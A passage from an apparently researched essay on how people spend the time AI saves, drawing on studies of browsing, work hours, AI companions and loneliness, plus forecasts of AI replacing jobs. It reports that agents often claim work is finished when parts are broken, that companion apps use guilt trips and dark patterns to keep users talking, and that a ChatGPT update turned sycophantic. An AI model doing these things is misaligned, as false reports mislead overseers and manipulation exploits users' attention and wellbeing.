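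Still, the experiment weakens the case for value. Brynjolfsson and Aral and their colleagues asked what people would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed, so their totals may include a good deal of money that people want only to make up for being left out. This probably matters less for television, because someone who skips a popular series may miss some conversation at lunch but will still get invited to parties.

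### An experiment that could narrow the disagreement

Most experiments so far have paid individuals to quit social media while their friends kept using it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these experiments can't show the effect of a whole society taking up social media, because that also changes life for people who never join. A girl who deletes Instagram for three weeks still goes to a school where everyone else is on it. Quitting after years of use may also have different effects from never having started. Felton recommends randomizing whole groups of people instead of individuals.

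Researchers in the English city of Bradford plan to test limits on pupils' social media use. They will randomly choose some school year groups to use an app that restricts it, for example to an hour a day with none between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., while other year groups carry on as usual (Bradford Institute for Health Research, *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*). Born in Bradford, the research program behind the trial, planned to launch it in autumn 2026 with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. The trial should show whether cutting down together reduces anxiety or gives teenagers more time with friends. But it won't cover adults, and it limits only social media, so pupils could watch television instead.

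A trial could recruit groups of adult friends and ask some or all members of each group to halve their total recreational screen time, including television, for six months. In some groups only one person would cut down, in others everyone would, and in a third set everyone would cut down and the group would also get a free weekly activity together. The researchers would collect diaries and use all three measures of welfare: the payment people wanted for cutting down, both before and after the six months; their feelings at random moments; and their satisfaction with life.

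If people felt no better after six months and still wanted as much money to keep cutting down, their old screen time was probably worth the hours. If they felt better and asked for much less, their original price had mostly reflected habit. If people felt better only where whole groups cut down, that would point to a trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues describe. If they felt better only where they also got the weekly activity, that would suggest they had been short of other things to do. Some people might feel happier with less television and go back to it anyway, and no experiment can show whether their feelings or their choice should be trusted.

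## What happens to the time AI saves

Artificial intelligence has also begun to free up people's time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people now use it and other chatbots, which answer questions and write text on request, to finish work and errands faster.

Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot to finish a report in three hours instead of four. She can use the saved hour for more work by starting the next report. She can take it as slack, meaning free time during paid hours, by having a longer lunch. Or she can go home early, as forecasters of shorter workweeks expected. Researchers have found signs of all three, and one study found longer working days in the jobs most exposed to AI.

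### More leisure on home computers

The main evidence on life outside work comes from web browsing. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records of the websites that more than 200,000 American households visited on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. They had a language model sort the 160,000 most visited sites by purpose. It classified Facebook and the sports site ESPN as leisure, YouTube as mixed, and Google, Amazon and homework sites as productive, meaning useful but unpaid tasks such as studying, shopping and looking for a job.

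Blank and colleagues measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main things people do. Households with more of this browsing had more to gain from ChatGPT, and more of them went on to try it. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area. Comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would have been misleading, because a woman who loses her job might start using it to write cover letters and also have more time for games.

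For each step up in this measure, households were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing grew by 2.9 percent more. If ChatGPT caused all of that extra growth, it must have come from the households that adopted ChatGPT because of their earlier habits. Dividing 2.9 by 1.9 gives an increase for those households of about 1.5, or 150 log points. A log point is close to 1 percent for small changes, but large changes compound, so 150 log points means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. The share of browsing time that went to leisure rose by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change.

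Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped households finish useful tasks faster and that the households spent the saved time on leisure. Browsing records support part of this. In the half-hours around ChatGPT use, 80 percent of browsing was on productive sites and only 8 percent on leisure sites, so most people were probably not using the chatbot for company or fun.

The figure of 4.5 is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from an increase of about a tenth to an 18-fold increase. The method also magnifies small errors because it divides by 1.9 percent, which is the same as multiplying by about 50. If the more exposed households would have increased their leisure browsing by 1 percent more than the others anyway, perhaps because their teenagers had finished school and no longer needed homework sites, that alone would account for a third of the effect. A large error of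 this kind is less likely, though, because browsing in more and less exposed households followed similar paths in the year before ChatGPT came out.

The source of the extra leisure time is also unclear. If ChatGPT had freed time by speeding up useful tasks, time on productive sites should have fallen. Instead it stayed the same, while total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its old level. The extra hours must have come from activities outside the data, which do not cover phones, television or anything offline. A household that moved its games from a phone to a laptop would appear in the data to have gained leisure.

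Blank and colleagues instead infer the time saving from a model. Online leisure is a leisure luxury, so it grows faster than total browsing, but productive browsing normally grows too. The increase they found in leisure browsing would usually come with almost three times as much productive browsing. Because productive browsing stayed flat, they infer that households became 76 to 176 percent more efficient and got more done in the same time. Higher efficiency could explain why productive browsing did not grow, but not why total browsing did.

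The result also applies only to households that took up ChatGPT because of what they used to do online. It may not hold for households that took it up for other reasons, such as a friend's recommendation. The study is fair evidence that these households used their computers more for leisure, and weaker evidence that they had more free time.

### Longer days in exposed jobs

Time diaries cover the whole day, including time away from a computer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used diaries from the American Time Use Survey to compare 2022 with 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, and left out the technology industry. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

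They also studied diaries from 2004 to 2023, using patents to measure each occupation's exposure to AI of all kinds. In these diaries, the same move up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. Most of the lost leisure was off-screen, such as relaxing, socializing and traveling, while time spent on television and games hardly changed. That breakdown covers the whole twenty years, so it does not show what people gave up after ChatGPT arrived.

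Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why AI might lengthen the working day. One is that it makes an hour of work more valuable, so people have a reason to work more. Wages were indeed higher in occupations where AI mainly assists workers rather than replacing them. Another reason is that AI makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in occupations more exposed to monitoring technology.

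The third reason is that workers often don't receive the gains. Hours rose more where a few employers dominate hiring, which leaves workers little power to bargain over hours or pay. Hours also rose more where firms face strong competition and pass their savings on to customers. Workers in these jobs produce more without getting much richer, so the income effect does little to shorten their week.

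All three reasons are plausible, but ChatGPT users alone can't account for a difference of 3.75 hours a week. In July 2023, only 12 percent of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work, according to a Pew Research survey that Blank and colleagues cite. Even if the share of workers using it was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed jobs than in the less exposed ones, each of those extra users would have had to work 15 more hours a week to produce the difference.

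People who didn't use ChatGPT may have worked longer too, if their employers began to expect more of everyone. The link between AI and longer hours was stronger in states where people had searched for ChatGPT more often, which suggests that AI played some part. But desk jobs were also changing in other ways after the pandemic, which probably explains some of the increase.

### Slack in Korea and new tasks in Denmark

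In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) report a mid-2025 survey in which 5,512 Korean workers estimated how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks and how much they produced. Those who had used AI in the past week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though about half of them saved almost nothing. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, was 1.4 percent.

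Workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as slack. Those who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed, as one would expect if they had kept some of the time for themselves.

The direct evidence of slack is more modest. Among users, the share of time at work spent not working rose by 1.3 percentage points. It would have risen by about three points if they had stayed at work as long as before and taken all the saved time as slack. Some may have gone home earlier. The lack of a correlation also doesn't show that output stayed the same, because the correlation would still be zero if every user had produced a tenth more, regardless of how much time they saved.

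Danish workers gave a different answer. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024 in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Among those who used chatbots, 85 percent said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and about 30 percent did more of the task they had sped up. Fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

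Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' hours had changed no differently from those of comparable non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3 percent, so workers can't have taken all of it as shorter recorded hours.

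Some of the "other tasks" exist only because of AI. About a third of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved checking chatbot output or making sure that people used chatbots properly. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. When a student saves an hour on an essay, a teacher may have to spend part of an hour working out who wrote it.

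### Working with AI agents

Those four studies mostly concern chatbots, which a person has to prompt one step at a time. In 2026 many programmers use AI agents, which can carry out a whole task, such as writing and testing a new feature, with much less help. People report saving much more time with agents. Technical workers surveyed for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reported saving a median of nine hours a week with coding agents.

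Few workers save much time with AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Those workers could in principle take a day off every week and still get as much done as before.

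Programmers show little sign of using the time AI saves to work less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had told them to double their output. After they adopted AI, the number of days they were active rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. The share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, and the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. These figures overstate any increase in hours, because someone who produces more also leaves more timestamps. The growth in output came mainly from producing more on each day worked, and extra days accounted for only about a fifth of it.

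Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI made work more intense instead of reducing it. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they spent two days a week at an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025, and interviewed about forty of them. Workers ran several agents at once and returned to tasks they had long put off, according to a passage from their report quoted in Willison's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026). The staff seem to have taken on much of the extra work without being told to, though this is one company in an industry unusually keen on AI.

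Postponed tasks also make reported savings hard to interpret. Many of the workers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* used agents for tasks they would otherwise have put off. If a programmer spends an hour using an agent for a job that would have taken her ten hours by hand, she may report saving nine hours, even if she would never have done the job by hand and has added an hour to her week. Her estimate also leaves out any extra work for other people. More than half of those asked had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, and it took up a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

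People can produce more without a heavier workload. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83 percent of developers said agents had reduced their workload, and 72 percent said their tasks took less mental effort. But supervising agents was demanding, and 41 percent said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

Evidence on other office workers is weaker. In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans with computer-based jobs, 46 percent of AI users said their employers expected them to handle more, and 26 percent put saved time into extra work, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Hubstaff, which sells employee time-tracking software, paid for the poll. Moore's *'The goal can’t simply be AI usage'* (2026) describes a report that people using AI work up to 90 extra minutes a day. Some of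 those people may have turned to AI because they were already busy. Suh and Oh found that Koreans with longer working weeks were more likely to use it.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured:

| Study | Latest data | Where the time seemed to go | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | 2024 | Leisure on home computers | Phones, television, offline time |
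| Jiang and colleagues | 2023 | Longer work, less leisure | Whether each person used AI |
| Suh and Oh | Mid-2025 | Slack at work | Output, except by workers' own estimates |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 2024 | Other tasks | Unrecorded hours |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | 2026 | More output | Work that leaves no timestamp |

The Danish and American results on hours conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with other people in the same occupation. If AI led everyone in an occupation to work longer, including people who never used it, their comparison would miss the increase. Jiang and colleagues compared whole occupations, so they would detect such a change, along with the effects of anything else that happened to those occupations in 2023. Official records may also miss it when a salaried worker answers email at night or leaves early on Friday.

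Who controls the time probably matters as well. People can use time saved at home as they like, but employers largely set the hours at work, so an accountant who finishes a report early usually can't leave. She will write another if her manager wants more, but she can slow down if the manager expects a fixed number and can't see how long each one takes. The company that ordered its developers to double their output got more work, while Suh and Oh think fixed quotas help explain the slack in Korea. Cawley (2026) reports in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* that most ordinary workers disagree, which would make sense if bosses have more freedom to leave when they finish.

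AI agents may make it even harder for workers to use saved time outside work, because they free it in small pieces. A developer who waits ten minutes for an agent to finish can start a second agent or look at her phone, but she can't go home.

The oldest results are now a poor guide to how much time AI saves. Savings of 3 or 4 percent come from surveys in 2024 and 2025, when most people used AI only as a chatbot. The Danish finding that hours did not change is weak evidence about someone who now saves a full day a week, since few workers in 2024 had that much time to take off. The diaries that Jiang and colleagues used end only 13 months after ChatGPT's release. Employers' control over working hours has changed much less, so the finding that workers rarely go home early may stay accurate longer than the estimates of time saved.

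### Data that could decide between them

Researchers could test the claim about longer days now, because the American survey's diaries for 2024 and 2025 are available. If AI lengthened the working day in exposed jobs in 2023, the effect should have grown as many more people began to use it. If the gap has closed instead, something else about 2023 probably caused it. The survey could also include a question about whether people used AI on the day they describe, which would distinguish users from others in the same occupation.

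An experiment could show whether employers' rules keep people at work. A large company could give AI agents to some randomly chosen teams before others. It would have to choose whole teams because an agent that saves one person time can leave a colleague with more work to check. Half of the teams with agents would work their normal hours, and the other half could leave on full pay once they had done as much work as they used to. Everyone would keep a diary of the whole day and let researchers log how they used their phones and work computers.

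If the teams that were allowed to leave early went home, and the others took on extra tasks or had idle time, the rules on leaving would explain most of what studies have found. If the teams allowed to leave stayed and took on more work, they might be hoping for a promotion, afraid of losing their jobs, or enjoying what they could now get done. Interviews could help separate these reasons, and the company could promise some teams that leaving early would not count against them.

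## Whether AI companions and generated media will take the freed hours

People can also spend the time AI saves them on AI itself. Some talk to chatbots for company, and others play games with them or use them to make pictures and songs. Television took up about as many hours as Americans gained in leisure after 1965, so a new and more appealing kind of entertainment could take up the next gain too.

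### Minutes a day so far

The American Time Use Survey publishes no separate figure for chatbots, so the broadest totals are estimates by market research firms. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. It also estimated that people spent about 23 billion hours on AI websites in the first three months of the year. Together, app and website use comes to roughly three minutes a day for every person alive, including use for work.

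People still spend far more time on other media than on AI apps. In 2025 they spent 48 billion hours in AI apps and 5.3 trillion in mobile apps of all kinds, TechSpot reports. Sensor Tower estimates that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, or about seven minutes a day. People spend about 90 minutes a day on social media, according to *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025*, and the average American watches 157 minutes of television a day.

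A small group uses chatbots almost as much as other people watch television. Apptopia, another research firm, estimated that the top tenth of ChatGPT users averaged 139 minutes a day in December 2025. Much of this use may be for work, which is how Apptopia explains the even longer hours of Claude's heaviest users.

Direct measurements cover far fewer people. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) tracked 308 Americans' web browsing on their computers, starting in May 2025. Those who used chatbots did so in only about 8 percent of their browsing sessions.

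If time in AI apps kept doubling every year, it would make up about a quarter of all app time by 2030. But forecasters in the 1950s also extended a recent trend when they predicted a four-day week, and that trend stopped.

Nobody seems to have a good figure for time spent watching AI-generated video. App trackers record which app a person has open, so they count time spent watching an AI-made clip on YouTube as YouTube time.

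### How much chatbot use is for company or fun

OpenAI's records suggest that few people use ChatGPT mainly for company. In a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role play 0.4 percent, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A broader category, "expressing," which includes reflection, exploration and play, made up 11 percent in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

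Work fell from 51.6 percent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 32.2 percent in September 2026, while requests involving images and other media rose from 2.0 to 8.8 percent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Practical guidance, such as tutoring, fitness advice and how to fix things, is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent.

This doesn't mean that two-thirds of ChatGPT use is leisure, since asking for a dinner recipe, for example, is home production. The data also leave out business accounts, so the measured work share would fall if employees switched to accounts their employers pay for. They count requests, so a one-line question about the weather has the same weight as a long message about a divorce.

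Surveys find more use of AI for companionship than the message counts suggest. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In another British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20 percent had tried a companion app, which offers an invented character to talk to, but only about 1.5 percent of the whole sample used one daily.

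Younger people are more likely to use AI for company. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, the odds fell by about 2 percent with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were less than half of a 20-year-old's. People over 65 sent only 2.7 percent of ChatGPT requests in September 2026, though their share had tripled in two years. They have the most leisure and watch the most television, so AI can't take over most free time unless they use it much more.

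### How AI could hold attention differently

A television program costs so much to make that it has to suit a large audience. AI can make a story or a song for one person at almost no cost. A woman who likes detective stories set in her home town could have a new one every evening. In the model of leisure luxuries, this personalization would raise the quality of the activity and perhaps make her tire of it more slowly.

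A chatbot also replies, so it can fit into parts of the day that television can't. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had coffee with an AI companion, checked in with it around lunch and spent the evening with it. Another chatted with one on the couch with the television on while her husband was upstairs. A time diary would probably record her evening as watching television.

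Developers also train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their replies, usually after short conversations. To test where this might lead, Kirk and colleagues made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of their 2,028 participants to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

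At first, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, so early ratings overstated how much people would like a friendly chatbot in the long run. But people who talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that gap grew over time. They also became more inclined to seek out AI companions in future. Moderate warmth worked best, since the warmest version put people off somewhat.

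Kirk and colleagues also let some versions remember earlier conversations, but this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. But four weeks of short, assigned chats may be too little for memory to matter, and some people in *Intimate Strangers by Design* valued their shared history with a companion.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after users complained that ChatGPT had become cloying and "sycophantic," according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. But that August it reversed a decision to retire an older model, GPT-4o, after some users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with it.

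### Subscriptions and advertising

Every reply costs the seller computing power, so whether long conversations are good for business depends on who pays. Suppose an hour of chat costs a company 5 cents to provide. One user pays $20 a month, and another pays nothing but sees advertisements that earn 8 cents an hour:

| Hours of chat a month | Profit from the subscriber | Profit from the user who sees ads |
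|---|---|---|
| 10 | $19.50 | $0.30 |
| 100 | $15.00 | $3.00 |

(Invented figures.)

A company that sells an AI companion by subscription loses money when a subscriber chats for longer, so it doesn't have the reason to prolong conversations that it would have if longer chats made it money. But it still has a reason to encourage attachment, because subscribers who are attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel.

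OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, and extended them from May, according to Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The ads appear only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. These are the plans people use least for work, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). In September, about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan were unrelated to work. ChatGPT is thus becoming an ad-funded product mainly for people who use it in their own time.

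Advertising may reward long chats less strongly than long television viewing. An advertiser would probably pay more to reach someone who has just asked which mattress to buy than to reach someone who has talked about a breakup for an hour. If so, OpenAI would gain more from encouraging shopping questions than from keeping people company.

Companies that make companion apps have less reason to let users leave, because conversation is the whole product. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. It examined five popular apps and found many features borrowed from games, as well as many "dark patterns," designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make.

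For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the business researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes to AI companions on six popular apps. In about two out of five, the companion replied with something like a guilt trip or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies kept people in the conversation up to 14 times as long by some measures. Curiosity or anger kept them there more than enjoyment did, and the same tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on interviews with people who were dating an AI companion or had stopped, but interviews can't show how common trouble leaving is.

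### Trials of loneliness and time with other people

Some studies have found that chatbots make people less lonely, including a 2026 paper on companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even brief use reduced loneliness, and one that suggested chatbots had helped prevent suicides.

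Longer trials have mostly found little or no benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, four weeks of conversation did not detectably improve psychological or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

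Fang and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who became lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more. On average, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

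The same trial shows that design affects how long people use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. People may have spent longer with the voices than with text because speech is slower than reading, but that would not explain the difference between the two voices.

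The best evidence that chatbots take up time users would otherwise spend with other people comes from asking users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and blocked more than thirty AI services in participants' browsers.

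Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about 4 in every 100 others. People also saw others in person more often. The gap in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, though its average was not statistically significant. Mood and working hours did not clearly change. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had quit for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

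These people had not been using ChatGPT as a friend, since only 3.2 percent of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues. The effect was no larger for people who normally spent more time on ChatGPT each day. A two-minute recipe request can replace a half-hour call to someone's mother, so minutes of use may be a poor guide to how much company people lose.

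Zhao and colleagues' result needs to be replicated. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the other group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants knew what they had given up, and may have looked for benefits when they described their social lives. All of them had been willing to quit for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out people who rely heavily on AI.

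### Instead of television, or instead of friends

No study here shows that the time people spend using AI came from television, and in Blank and colleagues' data, households that took up ChatGPT spent more time on ordinary leisure websites. The growth of practical guidance and image-making on ChatGPT does fit the hopeful view that AI will replace passive viewing with something better. A man who spends an evening learning Italian from a chatbot, or making a song for his daughter's birthday, is closer to Keynes's "art of life" than he would be watching a detective series.

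A companion could also help people who have nobody else to talk to. Americans aged 65 to 74 watch over four hours of television a day and spend about half an hour socializing. If some of them replaced two hours of television with talking to a companion, they might lose no human company. The trials provide little evidence about this age group, since the average participant in Fang and colleagues' study was 40.

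The worry is that people will settle for AI companions in place of human company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, found that people who kept using AI for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they interacted less with other people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes similar research, in which lonely people turned to companions and then became more isolated. Neither result proves that companions caused the harm, because people who are losing touch with their friends have more reason to keep using them.

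The evidence that AI reduces time with other people is stronger when it is used for ordinary errands than for companionship. Zhao and colleagues' trial is the only one of these studies that took AI away from randomly chosen people and measured their time with others. Most of the trials that added a chatbot assigned only a few minutes of use a day, which is too little to displace much. The models in Fang's and Kirk's trials are also well behind today's, and nobody has run a comparable trial of generated video.

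### Measurements for the next few years

The American Time Use Survey could add a category for time spent with AI and ask whether it was for work, chores, learning, company or fun. It would also need to record chatbot use as a secondary activity, as it already does with child care, or it would miss people who use a chatbot while doing something else. If AI use rose over several years while television fell from its 157 minutes a day and socializing stayed near 35, that would suggest AI was replacing television rather than time with other people. If television held steady and socializing kept falling, that would support the worry that AI was replacing human company, though other causes would have to be ruled out.

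AI companies could publish minutes of use by age, purpose and plan, instead of only shares of messages. OpenAI could also start showing advertisements to randomly chosen groups of free users at different times. That would show how people react to the ads, but not whether the company redesigns ChatGPT to hold their attention. To check for such changes, outside researchers could send the same test conversations to the free and paid versions every few months and record how often each version prompts the user to continue. Video platforms could label AI-made clips and report how long people watch them.

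A trial could give some lonely older people an AI companion, others a weekly visit from a volunteer, a third group both, and a fourth neither. It should last at least a year, because Kirk and colleagues saw people's first impressions wear off within a month. Diaries would show whether the conversations replaced television, and phone records could show whether people still called their families.

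## Forecasting free time and welfare if AI replaces most paid work

So far AI saves most workers little time, and AI apps take up only a few minutes of the average person's day. The heads of AI companies expect far larger changes within one or two decades, and some have begun to guess what people would do without jobs. Like Keynes, they make claims about output, hours, activities and welfare, though few address all four.

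### What people forecast in 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, "My prediction is that work will be optional." He said he didn't know what "long term" was, then put this 10 to 20 years away, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared future jobs to sports, video games and growing vegetables at home. If people worked only as often as they garden, they would work very little, since Americans spent 1.7 hours a week on gardens and pets in 2003.

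Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects "radical abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, published by the World Economic Forum, he said that sharing the new wealth might be easier than replacing the meaning and purpose people get from jobs. He was hopeful because people already do many things for reasons other than money, "from extreme sports to art." Keynes had also expected the economic problem to be the easier one.

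Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned at the same event that within one to five years the pace of change would "overwhelm our ability to adapt." In 2025 he had suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years, while OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear amid unprecedented wealth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites both forecasts and asked 69 economists for their own figures.

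In the fastest scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 4.2 points of that fall to AI. With a 38.5-hour week, those 4.2 points equal about 1.6 hours a week per adult, less than the Japanese gained from their shorter legal week. The economists were very unsure, however. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives their 80 percent range for the share in 2050 as 45.5 to 61 percent.

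| Forecaster | Output | Hours | Activities | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Money stops mattering | Work optional in 10–20 years | Work as a hobby | – |
| Hassabis | "Radical abundance" | – | Art, extreme sports, exploring space | Hopeful, but meaning is harder than money |
| Amodei | – | 10–20% unemployment within five years | – | People may not adapt in time |
| Altman | Unprecedented wealth | "Whole classes of jobs" gone | – | – |
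| Median economist, fastest scenario | 3.5% growth a year | 55% in the labor force in 2050 | Not asked | Not asked |

(Covers only the statements described above.)

### Why the hours may fill up again

Those who think the past is a good guide expect people to find new things to want, employers to keep offering full-time jobs, and institutions to change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the argument about institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Many of the economists in the survey gave similar reasons, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

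If the change is gradual and pay rises with output, the income effect probably won't shorten the working week much. At 3 percent growth a year, pay doubles in about 24 years. If the income effect is as large as economists estimated by comparing countries, that doubling would shorten a 40-hour week by only about three hours.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is mainly about speed, though, so someone could accept all of it and still expect most paid work to disappear by 2100. The argument that new wants keep people employed also depends on human labor being needed to satisfy them, which AI could change. When Americans began buying televisions, somebody had to build, sell and repair them. If machines can do all of that for the next new product, people can go on wanting more without creating jobs for one another.

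### Why the next time could be different

In *A World Without Work*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) argues that machines replace people at some tasks and raise the demand for their work at others. People who feared mass unemployment in the past kept underestimating this demand. Susskind thinks it may now weaken, because AI can take on more and more of those other tasks too. He expects a gradual "withering" of demand for human work.

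Wages could then fall even as output grows rapidly. Karger and colleagues describe a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

As wages rose, each day off cost more in lost pay, and this substitution effect helped keep people at work even as they grew richer. If wages collapsed, a day off would cost almost nothing, so people would have less reason to work. But they would also be poorer, and this income effect would lead them to work more. Whether they work less therefore depends on whether they have other income.

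The earlier model of hours and wages can show how much this matters. Let N be income that doesn't come from work, and measure hours (h), the hourly wage (w) and N against their old levels. With σ at 1.23 and φ at 1, as before, a worker prefers the hours that satisfy

h = w × (w × h + N)^(−1.23)

For someone who used to work 40 hours a week, this gives:

| Hourly wage | Hours with no other income | Hours with payments equal to her old salary |
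|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 23 |
| Half | 43 | 16 |
| A tenth | 51 | 4 |

She would want to work 51 hours a week for about an eighth of her old pay if she had nothing else to live on, but would hardly work at all if she received the payments. So the same fall in wages could lead to Musk's optional work or a new kind of poverty, depending on who owns the machines and whether the government shares out the proceeds.

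The economists expect ownership to become more concentrated. In the fastest scenario, they forecast that the richest tenth of American households would hold 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. In the newspaper round table *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary*, Autor, Korinek and Sarin (2026) discuss what could replace wages as the main way of spreading the gains from growth, including broader ownership of capital and a universal basic income.

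Political support for such payments is uncertain. Musk has proposed a "universal high income" without explaining how it would work. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, contrasts this with Musk's complaint, made that August, about the free bread of ancient Rome. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 48 percent of the public supported a basic income and 57 percent a job guarantee. The higher support for a job guarantee may mean that many people want a job as well as the money, or that they trust a wage more than a government payment.

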